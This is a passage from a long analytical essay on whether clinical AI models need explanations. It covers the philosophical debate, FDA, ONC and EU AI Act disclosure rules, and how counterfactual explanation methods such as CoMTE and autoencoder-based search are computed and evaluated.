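How much weight a doctor's disagreement with a model deserves also depends on how the model's accuracy compares with hers. Grote contrasts a system that reads mammograms about as well as a radiologist with one that predicts kidney failure far better than any clinician could. In the first case, her judgment deserves about as much weight as the model's output. In the second, she usually needs a concrete reason to disagree, and Grote worries that she can't tell when she has one if the model is opaque.

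### Explaining the system instead of the output

Theunissen and Browning reject both of Holm's views. They think an accuracy score means little to a clinician who doesn't know how the developers obtained it, and that a post hoc explanation means little to one who has no grounds for trusting the developers. In their view, clinicians need an institutional explanation, an account of what the developers designed the system to do, which patients' data they used, how clinicians took part, how the system performed in real clinics, and when the next audit is due. They compare it to the trust behind a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust how surgeons are trained, licensed and overseen.

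Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to a much-discussed neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors thought this absurd. London replied that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, because hospitals treat people with both conditions early and aggressively. Theunissen and Browning add that a post hoc explanation would have shown that asthma was the main reason for the low score, which would have left the doctors as puzzled as before. The doctors needed to know that the model predicts death under usual treatment, not how ill the patient would be without it.

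That is right about what resolves the puzzle, but it understates the value of the post hoc explanation. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered the risk score will at least ask why, while one who sees only the low score may send the patient home.

Theunissen and Browning also describe a woman who had just finished gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors told her that a system predicted a much lower chance of recurrence if she had another round, and they pressed her to accept. They couldn't say how the system had been trained, which cancers it handled best, which factors it used or when it had last been evaluated. This is one anecdote, told by a friend. Still, three of those four questions concern the system as a whole, and a good institutional explanation would have answered them.

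The approach has two weaknesses. Much of the account comes from the company that sells the product. The account also provides little information about a single disputed patient, unless he belongs to a group for which the developers report poor results. For example, a skin-cancer model trained mostly on light skin might have poor reported results for patients with dark skin.

Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually sufficient justification when treating current patients, and that a busy intensive care doctor couldn't do her job if she insisted on understanding every mechanism. Future patients, however, need research into why things happen, because a model built on associations alone can fail as soon as circumstances change. This is a good reason for researchers to study causes, but a much weaker one for using post hoc explanations, which describe the model rather than the disease.

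They do insist on one kind of transparency for today's patient, namely clear definitions. A review they cite found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, yet most interpretations of it left out urine output, the standard's best indicator of prognosis. A doctor who reads that such a model is 95 per cent accurate doesn't know which definition of kidney injury that figure refers to.

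Grote would rather make the model itself interpretable by design, and he distinguishes two ways of doing so. The strong version uses only simple structures, such as short weighted sums, and he doubts that it is feasible for many medical tasks. The moderate version is a deep network that includes parts people can follow. His example is a network for mammograms that imitates the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. He thinks the moderate version has the best chance of helping clinicians decide when to overrule a model and developers notice when it has learned something irrelevant.

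### Fool's gold or a useful approximation?

Most hospitals that buy an opaque model can't redesign it, so they must often choose between a post hoc explanation and none. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, advise against requiring post hoc explanations. They describe the usual method as fitting a second, simpler model to the opaque model's outputs. This copy is imperfect, since a perfect one could be used in place of the original. Its rationales need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, so users only feel that they understand, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation. And if regulators approved only models that such methods can explain well, patients might lose access to the most accurate ones.

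In the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a second criticism, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which area of a lung scan was important to the model's output, but not what in that area was important. The doctor has to infer that, and most likely assumes it was whatever she would have looked for herself. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

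Hatherley and colleagues grant that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning and argue that they can be useful all the same. They give three reasons:

- *Functional understanding.* In one study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this knows something about the model, even if the explanation doesn't reproduce its calculations.
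- *Team accuracy.* Radiologists who looked for lung lesions with a model's help were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat maps. They followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.
- *Justification.* Together with institutional information, an explanation gives a clinician evidence with which to defend her decision.

The radiology result is the most important of these because it is direct evidence that explanations can help clinicians detect errors. Ghassemi's objection implies the opposite, at least for images. But Hatherley and colleagues cite the radiology result as proof that explanations help under some conditions, and they acknowledge other experiments in which explanations increased overreliance or reduced the combined accuracy of people and models.

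Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors rely on human experts even though the experts' explanations are inexact and biased. This argument is less convincing, because a doctor can question a colleague, and the colleague can admit that she hadn't thought of something. A footnote in their paper, drawing on Babic and colleagues, supplies a better test, which is whether the decision would change if the stated reason no longer applied. A manager might cite lack of money when he turns down a proposal, though his real worry is his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money won't change his mind. A post hoc explanation fails in the same way if it attributes a prediction to a high potassium result and the prediction stays the same after the laboratory corrects that result.

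Cinà and colleagues answer Ghassemi by distinguishing kinds of data. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so she can't tell whether the model is responding to what she sees in the highlighted area. But she can judge whether a glucose level or a body mass index makes sense as a reason, and she can notice when a model treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. The criticism still applies to images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes post hoc methods as unstable, inconsistent with one another and only partly faithful to the models.

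Babic and colleagues count counterfactual explanations among the methods they criticise, but their main description of those methods fits counterfactuals poorly, since a counterfactual needs no simplified copy of the model. They even propose letting users request outputs for altered inputs as an alternative to explanations. Their example is a decision aid that a doctor and expectant parents use together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitating a baby who may be born at the limit of viability. The AICare team plans a very similar what-if feature.

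### What more evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is about facts. Premise 4 assumes that opaque models are more accurate, but whether they are depends on the task. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score, whereas Babic and colleagues expect simple models to be less accurate on images and genetic data. Studies are also needed to determine whether a model stays accurate in a new hospital, and whether explanations help doctors find the cases where they should overrule it.

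Other disagreements would remain however much data was collected. If trials showed that a model was better than doctors in every hospital, and that explanations did not change anyone's error rate, London would have no reason left to ask for an explanation. Holm would still want one for the woman with breast cancer, because he thinks her doctor owes her reasons as well as a good result.

Durán and Jongsma hold that we can be justified in believing a reliable model without an explanation, but that this belief doesn't settle what to do. If a model correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor will give antibiotics at once to be safe. Another will wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

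Even Babic and colleagues make an exception to their preference for accuracy. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would choose a model that everyone can inspect in advance and accept more errors for the sake of a fair procedure.

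## What must medical software disclose by law?

In the United States, a developer may be able to sell a program without review as a medical device if doctors can check the basis for its advice themselves. Otherwise, the program is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. The European Union has no such exemption. Most diagnostic software there already counts as a medical device, and from August 2028 it will also have to meet separate transparency requirements.

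A developer can disclose general facts about a model or reasons for a single output. General facts, such as the training data and the share of alerts that turn out to be right, are the same for every patient, and a hospital can study them before it buys the software. A reason for a single output might be that an alert depended on an outdated lactate result. Counterfactual explanations concern single outputs, but most of the legal duties concern general facts.

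### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in its current form on 29 January 2026, sets out how it reads the Act. To escape regulation, a program has to meet all four of these criteria:

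1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a practice guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

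For Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including the general method, the data (so that a doctor can judge whether those patients resemble hers) and the results of clinical studies;
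- the relevant findings for the patient in question, along with anything the program doesn't know about her, such as a missing or corrupted value.

Only the last item concerns an individual output. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the program applied its logic to their patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. None of this is binding, and a developer may satisfy the Act in another way. But FDA makes no exception for complicated or proprietary software.

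Two of the agency's examples show how much disclosure it considers enough. A program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes if it names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient meets the criteria for each option and flags missing data. This comes close to giving clinicians the supporting facts they need. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and state its purpose, users and patient population. It fails because they don't adequately disclose which items in the patient's record it considers or how the training cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity. The doctor also can't find out which key variables influenced a recommendation.

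Disclosure is easy for the kidney program because its developer only has to cite a published guideline. FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer may describe, so an opaque model isn't automatically excluded. However, the mammogram example suggests that general facts alone won't be enough for such a model.

### Why urgent software fails

According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice or miss something because the system didn't prompt her, and both are more likely when she has to act quickly.

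FDA used to consider time pressure under Criterion 3 as well as Criterion 4. At its March 2026 town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that it now counts only under Criterion 4. Their example was a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if the program predicts events at some future time, but if it uses the same inputs to predict events in the next 24 hours, it fails Criterion 4 and remains a device.

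The long-range version benefits from another change made in January. A program that gives only one recommendation normally fails Criterion 3, because FDA regards a single answer as a directive. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Software that suggests one particular antibiotic can therefore avoid regulation as a device, but its developer must still let the doctor review the basis for the suggestion.

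### Would a counterfactual show the basis?

The invented ward alarm would be a device no matter how well a counterfactual on the screen explained its alerts, because those alerts call for a prompt decision about a patient who may be deteriorating. The guidance names alarms for sepsis and for deterioration among its examples of devices. The alarm's inputs alone would probably not make it a device. FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information and generally treats vital signs taken at separate encounters the same way, although it classes hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

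Suppose a hospital removed the time pressure by using the same formula to pick stable patients for next week's case meeting. The doctor reads that the formula would not have picked her patient if the respiratory rate had been 25 instead of 28. This is true, but it leaves out lactate, where the weights came from, how often the formula is right, and whether its developers tested it on patients like hers. If the lactate result was 20 hours old, she wouldn't learn that either.

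A counterfactual alone would therefore not show the basis. It could form part of the patient-specific information that FDA recommends, especially if the software also offered a second counterfactual that changed lactate. For a model this small, it would be better to print the formula beside the patient's two values so the doctor could calculate the result. Printing the formula isn't practical for eCARTv5, so counterfactuals might be more useful there, but the doctor would still need the general facts from another source.

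Criterion 4 is also weaker than a duty to explain, because a developer who can't or won't disclose the basis for its product's recommendations can submit the product as a device. The guidance doesn't cover what devices must disclose. Criterion 4 therefore gives a nurse responding to an urgent alarm no right to an explanation, although she has the least time to work out the reasons herself.

Defenders of validation could accept that, provided devices were reviewed thoroughly. London's argument for doing without explanations assumed that trials would come first. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but that fewer than 2 per cent of cleared devices had support from randomised trials. It also cites a 2025 analysis which found that most of the public summaries manufacturers file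 for the most common route to clearance lacked details of the study design, the sample size or the patients' demographics.

### The model card that hospitals are about to lose

Separate US rules cover electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey reported in the Federal Register (2025), 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of physicians had a certified system.

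ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, introduced the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applies when a developer supplies a predictive tool as part of that software. From January 2025, these developers had to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the training data, the validation, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Developers also had to assess and reduce risks to safety, fairness, privacy and several other qualities.

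The card contains only general facts. Two patients with opposite predictions would have the same card, and no one could learn from it why the model made either prediction. The Dutch clinicians would, however, have found answers in it to many of their questions about data and validation.

ONC released a further rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026, which ends the requirement on 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule deletes the source attributes, the risk-management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It kept the criterion on decision support but took the model card out of it.

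The government gave three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* noted that, at the proposal stage, ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The department expects the entire rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

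Critics reply that the government should not judge the cards by how often clinicians use them. Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians consult them at the bedside but argues that they were always meant mainly for the committees that buy and monitor software. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point. The Regulatory Review adds that each buyer will now have to devise its own questions for every algorithm. It argues that the government should have kept the attributes in a machine-readable form, with a record of each version, so that hospitals could check them continuously.

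This answers the complaint about bedside use well, because a hospital can't compare two sepsis models if only one vendor publishes its validation results. Neither critic offers evidence that hospitals bought better tools because of the cards, though the requirement had been in force for less than two years.

The critics also object that FDA doesn't regulate much of this software. To stay exempt under Criterion 4, decision-support software has to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic overlooks this requirement when it concludes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for such tools. But the developer usually decides for itself whether its product qualifies, and FDA doesn't check the disclosures before a hospital buys the software. The model card gave buyers a standard list of disclosures, which the non-binding guidance doesn't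 replace.

Nonalgorithmic draws a further lesson from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests. Clinicians' review raised the figure to 84 per cent, reversing more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials, and a model card can disclose that kind of interest. The approval figures support a different safeguard, which is to compare the AI's outputs with human decisions after launch. That comparison produced the figures, and a model card written before launch could not have included them.

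Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

### What the European AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment need such an assessment, and the ward alarm would too.

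Article 13 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy, the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of patients and the data behind the system. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If the ward alarm came with counterfactuals, its instructions would have to describe that feature, but the article doesn't clearly oblige the company to build one.

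A nurse who knows how often a high eCARTv5 score precedes death or intensive care can interpret the score in the sense that she knows how worried to be. She still doesn't know why this patient received it. The wording of Article 13 leaves room for a company to argue that knowing what a score predicts is enough to interpret an output.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but doesn't prescribe any. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not reduce the bias much when they are tired. FDA treats the same bias as a reason to doubt that anyone can review urgent advice, whereas the AI Act expects people to oversee urgent systems too, in proportion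 to the systems' risks and setting.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems that are regulated products, but an amendment agreed in 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed it to 2 August 2028. The same amendment moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, a European hospital has to rely mainly on the Medical Device Regulation, which also requires general facts about a device. Its instructions must already state the device's purpose, intended patients, performance and remaining risks.

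The duties could be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

### What a European patient can ask

Articles 13 and 14 serve the hospital and its staff, while Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. The right applies when a hospital relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

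Article 86 lets a patient demand reasons for an individual decision, even when a doctor made the final decision. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and some that decide who is eligible for public health services, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A patient whom software placed at the back of the queue in an emergency department could therefore invoke the article, while a patient on the ward with the hypothetical alarm probably could not. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unlikely to help anyone before December 2027.

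It is also unclear whether a counterfactual would satisfy the legal requirement. "You would have been seen sooner with a heart rate of 120" describes how the system's output could have changed, but the patient could also expect to hear what the nurse considered and whether she agreed with the software.

The legal case for counterfactuals comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An explicit right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in response to the dispute over this right.

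In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted counterfactual explanations as a possible way to inform people about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a plan costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the assessment had used and how, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

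Under the ruling, the law can require reasons for a single output, but the ruling rarely applies to bedside care. The right in Article 15 concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When an alarm sounds and a nurse examines the patient before anyone changes the treatment, people make the decision. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that use health data, allowing them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. And the right belongs to the patient, so a doctor can't use it to get an explanation from the company that sold the software.

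These rules can apply even when a human signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. It is unsettled how far this reasoning extends to hospitals. It probably doesn't apply to a ward where staff examine every patient who triggers an alert. A hospital that allocated intensive care beds strictly by risk score would be much closer to SCHUFA's position, and a patient refused a bed might be entitled to something like a counterfactual explanation.

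## How are counterfactuals computed, and how stable are they?

A hospital required to give a patient a counterfactual explanation would first have to choose one. For example, the hypothetical ward alarm would not have gone off if the respiratory rate had been 25, or if the lactate had been 2.4 instead. Software chooses between such candidates with a formula, and small decisions by the developer determine which one the clinician reads.

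### The search formula

Most methods give every altered version of the patient a cost and look for the cheapest. Wachter and colleagues proposed the usual formula, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, restate in general terms. For the alarm it comes to

cost = λ × (risk after the change − target risk)² + distance from the patient's real data

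The first term is the prediction loss, which shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one. The second term is the distance between the altered patient and the real one, which keeps the two similar. The developer chooses the weight λ to set how much extra distance to accept for an output closer to the desired one.

If λ is too small, the search fails. Suppose the target risk is 0.30, 6 breaths a minute and 1.0 mmol/L of lactate each count as one unit of distance, and the software tries whole breaths and tenths of a mmol/L. With λ at 10, the software leaves the patient's values unchanged. With λ at 100, it selects a respiratory rate of 26, but the risk is still 0.33 and the alert remains. With λ at 1,000, it selects a rate of 25, which ends the alert. The software therefore has to keep raising λ until the alert ends.

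The choice of distance measure matters just as much. The units of 6 and 1.0 are the standard deviations on this imaginary ward, or roughly how far patients typically are from the average. The table compares three valid counterfactuals under three distance measures.

| Altered patient | Risk | Sum of changes in raw units | Sum of changes in standard deviations | Sum of squared changes in standard deviations |
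|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate 25, lactate 3.0 | 0.299 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Respiratory rate 28, lactate 2.4 | 0.293 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Respiratory rate 26, lactate 2.8 | 0.297 | 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

All three columns use the same model and patient, but each ranks a different candidate first. In raw units, the lactate change is the smallest, but only because lactate values are small numbers. After scaling, the respiratory change is the smallest. With squaring, two modest changes add up to less than one large change, so the mixed candidate comes first.

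Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With raw squared distances, the search mostly changed the students' earlier grade averages, which have a narrow range, and barely changed their entrance exam scores. One student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Their preferred distance divides each absolute change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value, and adds up the results. A few extreme values hardly affect the median absolute deviation, which makes it useful for laboratory results. With this distance, the grade averages did not change, and the explanation for the first student changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34.

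The alarm is simple enough for software to try every combination. For a neural network, the software usually starts from an altered version of the patient and takes small steps that lower the loss until no small step lowers it further. This method, called hill climbing, can stop at a result that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest loss.

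### Few changes, a possible patient and more than one answer

The basic formula can return an explanation that nobody can use, so researchers have added requirements. Verma and colleagues turned these into a checklist for comparing methods.

Sparsity is the number of inputs that the explanation changes. Lower is better, because a clinician can think about two altered values but hardly about twenty. A search that minimises the sum of the absolute changes already favours changing few inputs. Some programs also restore the original values one by one after the search, as long as the output stays changed.

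A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a patient who could exist. *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals* (Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives an implausible example, in which the popular program DiCE explained a prediction about an intensive care patient by changing the oxygen saturation from 98 to −98 per cent and the heart rate from 60 to −60. Limits on each input would prevent these values, and Wachter and colleagues used such limits for their diabetes model. But limits on single inputs don't rule out impossible combinations, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic.

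A program can catch those only by comparing the altered patient with real ones. *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence* (Domnich and Vicente, 2024) describes several ways of doing so. One accounts for how inputs rise and fall together. Another, FACE, looks for a path to the counterfactual that runs through real cases. Domnich and Vicente's own program treats two cases as close if many short chains of similar cases connect them.

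They also want each change to be in a sensible direction. A bank shouldn't advise a couple to raise one partner's income and lower the other's, even if that would get them the loan. Similarly, for the alarm, a respiratory rate of 22 with a lactate of 3.5 gives a risk of 0.29 and no alert, although the lactate is worse than before. A nurse who read this might think that high lactate lowers the model's risk estimate.

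These demands can conflict. Domnich and Vicente's score for direction gives each input +1 if it moves the sensible way, −1 if it moves the other way and 0 if it stays the same, and takes the average. Lowering only the respiratory rate scores 0.5, whereas lowering both inputs scores 1. Because extra changes in the sensible direction raise the score, the program needs a separate penalty to limit the number of changes. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the score and the penalty, and can't work out the right balance from the patient's data.

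Diversity means offering several counterfactuals that change different inputs, such as one that changes the respiratory rate and another that changes lactate. Wachter and colleagues thought several explanations would often be more helpful than the single closest one. However, they take longer to read, which is a real drawback during a night shift.

### Borrowing measurements from another patient

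Hospital records contain series of measurements, and a program that altered each reading separately could produce a heart rate that jumps about in ways no heart does. CoMTE, the method that Brown and colleagues used for their ward model, avoids this by copying whole series from real records. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) introduced it to explain faults in supercomputers. Applied to a ward, it works as follows:

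1. The software looks through the training data for patients whom the model correctly places in the desired group, such as those below the alert threshold. It picks the few who most resemble the patient. These are the possible donors.
2. It replaces one of the patient's series, for instance the entire record of her respiratory rate, with the donor's, and runs the model. It then tries each of the other series in the same way.
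3. It keeps the replacement that moved the output furthest in the desired direction, and repeats the previous step with the remaining series until the output crosses the threshold.
4. It does this for every donor and returns the result with the lowest loss. The loss doesn't penalise replacing up to three series, because people tend to prefer short explanations.

The procedure can always reach a valid answer, since replacing every series would make the patient's data identical to the donor's, but it may miss the answer with the fewest replacements. Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They therefore also offer a faster version that tries random sets of replacements.

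Brown and colleagues took their donors from a random sample of 100 training records. Their explanations replaced between three and five of the model's 55 inputs, 3.8 on average.

The original tests were encouraging, though they used data from supercomputers and people making hand signals, not from patients. Ates and colleagues trained simple models that used fewer than ten of the available series, so they knew which ones mattered. CoMTE replaced only series that the model used, whereas the attribution method LIME sometimes included series that had no effect. CoMTE's explanations also varied less between similar cases than those of LIME and SHAP, another attribution method. But this stability score depends only on which series an explanation includes. If CoMTE's explanation used a respiratory rate of about 24 for one patient and about 14 for a very similar one, the two explanations would count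 as identical.

Copying whole series causes other problems. *M-CELS* (2024), which presents a rival method, argues that CoMTE changes far more of the data than necessary. If the explanation replaces two days of breathing measurements, a nurse can't tell whether the last hour or the whole two days mattered. The combined data may also be unrealistic, even though each series comes from a real patient. For example, the slow breathing may come from a donor with healthy lungs, while the oxygen readings come from a patient with pneumonia.

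Nagesh and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier method, which pastes only a stretch of another patient's record into the original. In their illustration, the heart rate suddenly drops from 150 to 50 where the two records meet. CoMTE does not create such jumps, but it still combines the measurements of two people.

### Generating a new patient

Nagesh and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, to generate the altered record instead of copying it. One compresses a patient's record into a few numbers, and the other rebuilds a record from them. Because the networks are trained on real patients' records, the records they build tend to resemble real ones.

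An ordinary autoencoder learns to return the record it received. Nagesh and colleagues train theirs to return a similar record that gets the opposite prediction. The prediction model itself stays fixed, and the training minimises the sum of four terms:

- the squared difference between the original record and the new one, which keeps them close;
- a penalty that keeps the compressed numbers within a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, so that the second network can build a sensible record from any point in it;
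- a penalty if the prediction model doesn't give the new record the opposite output, with a weight that the developer sets;
- the sum of the absolute differences, again with a weight, which encourages the network to leave most measurements alone.

When the paper's network was trained only to reverse the prediction, without the closeness term, it produced artificial cases far outside the range of the real data.

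The team tested the method on intensive care records. Two models used 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would need a ventilator or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, in the next 24 hours. In the counterfactual for one patient who was predicted not to need a vasopressor, systolic blood pressure fell from 100 to 70 and the other vital signs stayed the same. That makes sense because doctors give the drug to treat low blood pressure.

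The autoencoder's counterfactuals were valid less often than DiCE's, reversing the prediction in 85 per cent of cases for vasopressors and 90 per cent for ventilators, compared with 100 per cent for DiCE. They were much more plausible, as measured by how closely they resembled the training data. DiCE's counterfactual was the more likely of the two for only 2 per cent of patients. The autoencoder was also faster once trained, taking about a thousandth of a second per explanation.

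Three physicians then rated whether counterfactuals from both programs were plausible and relevant to the treatment, without knowing which program had produced them. For vasopressors, they accepted the autoencoder's counterfactuals in 22 of 30 ratings (73 per cent) and DiCE's in 7 of 30 (23 per cent). For ventilators, they accepted the autoencoder's in 18 of 30 (60 per cent) and DiCE's in 12 of 30 (40 per cent). The difference for vasopressors is large, but each percentage is based on only ten counterfactuals. "Relevant" also means that the explanation fits what doctors expect, so if a model had learned to predict vasopressor use from something irrelevant, an accurate explanation would have got a low rating.

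The lower validity would be easy to repair, at least in part, because software can run the model on each new record and withhold those that don't produce the intended prediction. Implausible records are harder to catch automatically. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer autoencoder method that improved plausibility by 18.7 per cent over earlier programs, but it was tested on radar recordings of gestures and on handwriting, not on clinical records.

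### What a perfect validity score means

Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, report a validity of 1.000, meaning that all 60 of their counterfactuals changed the model's output from "benign" to "malignant". They call this a clinical prerequisite and conclude that every explanation represents "a genuinely achievable diagnostic transition".

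The validity score of 1.000 is explained by a fallback step. If the search fails three times, the program copies values from the nearest patient in the other group, one at a time, until the model's output changes. This always works as long as the model puts that patient in the other group. When the team removed the main components of the search, alone or together, validity stayed at 1.000. Two of the four comparison methods also scored 1.000, and one of them, FACE, returns a real patient from the other group.

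Validity matters because a clinician who reads that a different value would have changed the model's output should be able to rely on that claim. The version of DiCE in this comparison failed that test two times out of three. But validity doesn't measure whether a patient with the altered values could exist, and Isa and colleagues didn't assess plausibility or consult clinicians.

It also cannot reveal a badly designed prediction task. All the patients in the data set had invasive breast cancer, so "benign" here means a less dangerous cancer. The paper assigns patients to the high-risk group if they have an advanced stage, affected lymph nodes, metastases or a triple-negative tumour (one without the three receptors that common drugs target). It lists the same facts among the model's inputs, so a counterfactual that adds an affected lymph node may only repeat the group's definition. The listed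 inputs also include whether the patient has died, which no one could know at diagnosis, yet a counterfactual that changed "alive" to "deceased" could still be valid.

The paper's result on sparsity is more informative. Its explanations changed 2.4 inputs on average, compared with 11.9 for the next best method whose explanations were always valid. Without the step that undoes unnecessary changes, the average rose to 5.1.

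### Do good scores mean good explanations?

Researchers often compare methods by such scores because computing them is cheaper than asking people. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how people rate explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026). They generated counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and 167 members of the public rated 85 of them. Participants judged, among other things, whether each explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The team compared these ratings with seven standard scores, including the number of changed inputs, the size of the change, the distance from the training data and whether a second model agreed with the new classification.

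Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score, which compares the altered case's distance from its new class with its distance from the other classes, correlated significantly with overall quality. The correlation was weak, at 0.31, and all the others were below 0.1 in absolute value. For mushrooms, several scores had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings, while for obesity most correlations were positive, so a score that worked for one subject could mislead for another.

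For heart disease, the only one of the three that involves clinical measurements, no correlation was significant. The best combination of scores explained only a third of the variation in people's satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, and adding more scores made the prediction worse.

This is a warning against choosing a medical explanation method by its scores, but it doesn't prove that the scores are useless to clinicians. The heart-disease part had only 25 explanations, enough to detect a strong correlation but not a moderate one, and the participants were not doctors. Liedeker and colleagues also included only valid counterfactuals, so the study can't show how people react to invalid ones. The program that generated the counterfactuals, which searches near typical members of the desired class, found valid ones for only 25 of the 60 heart-disease patients in the test data.

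None of the seven scores measures stability, so a program could do well on all of them and still give the night nurse and the day doctor different reasons for the same alert.

### Pockets without patients

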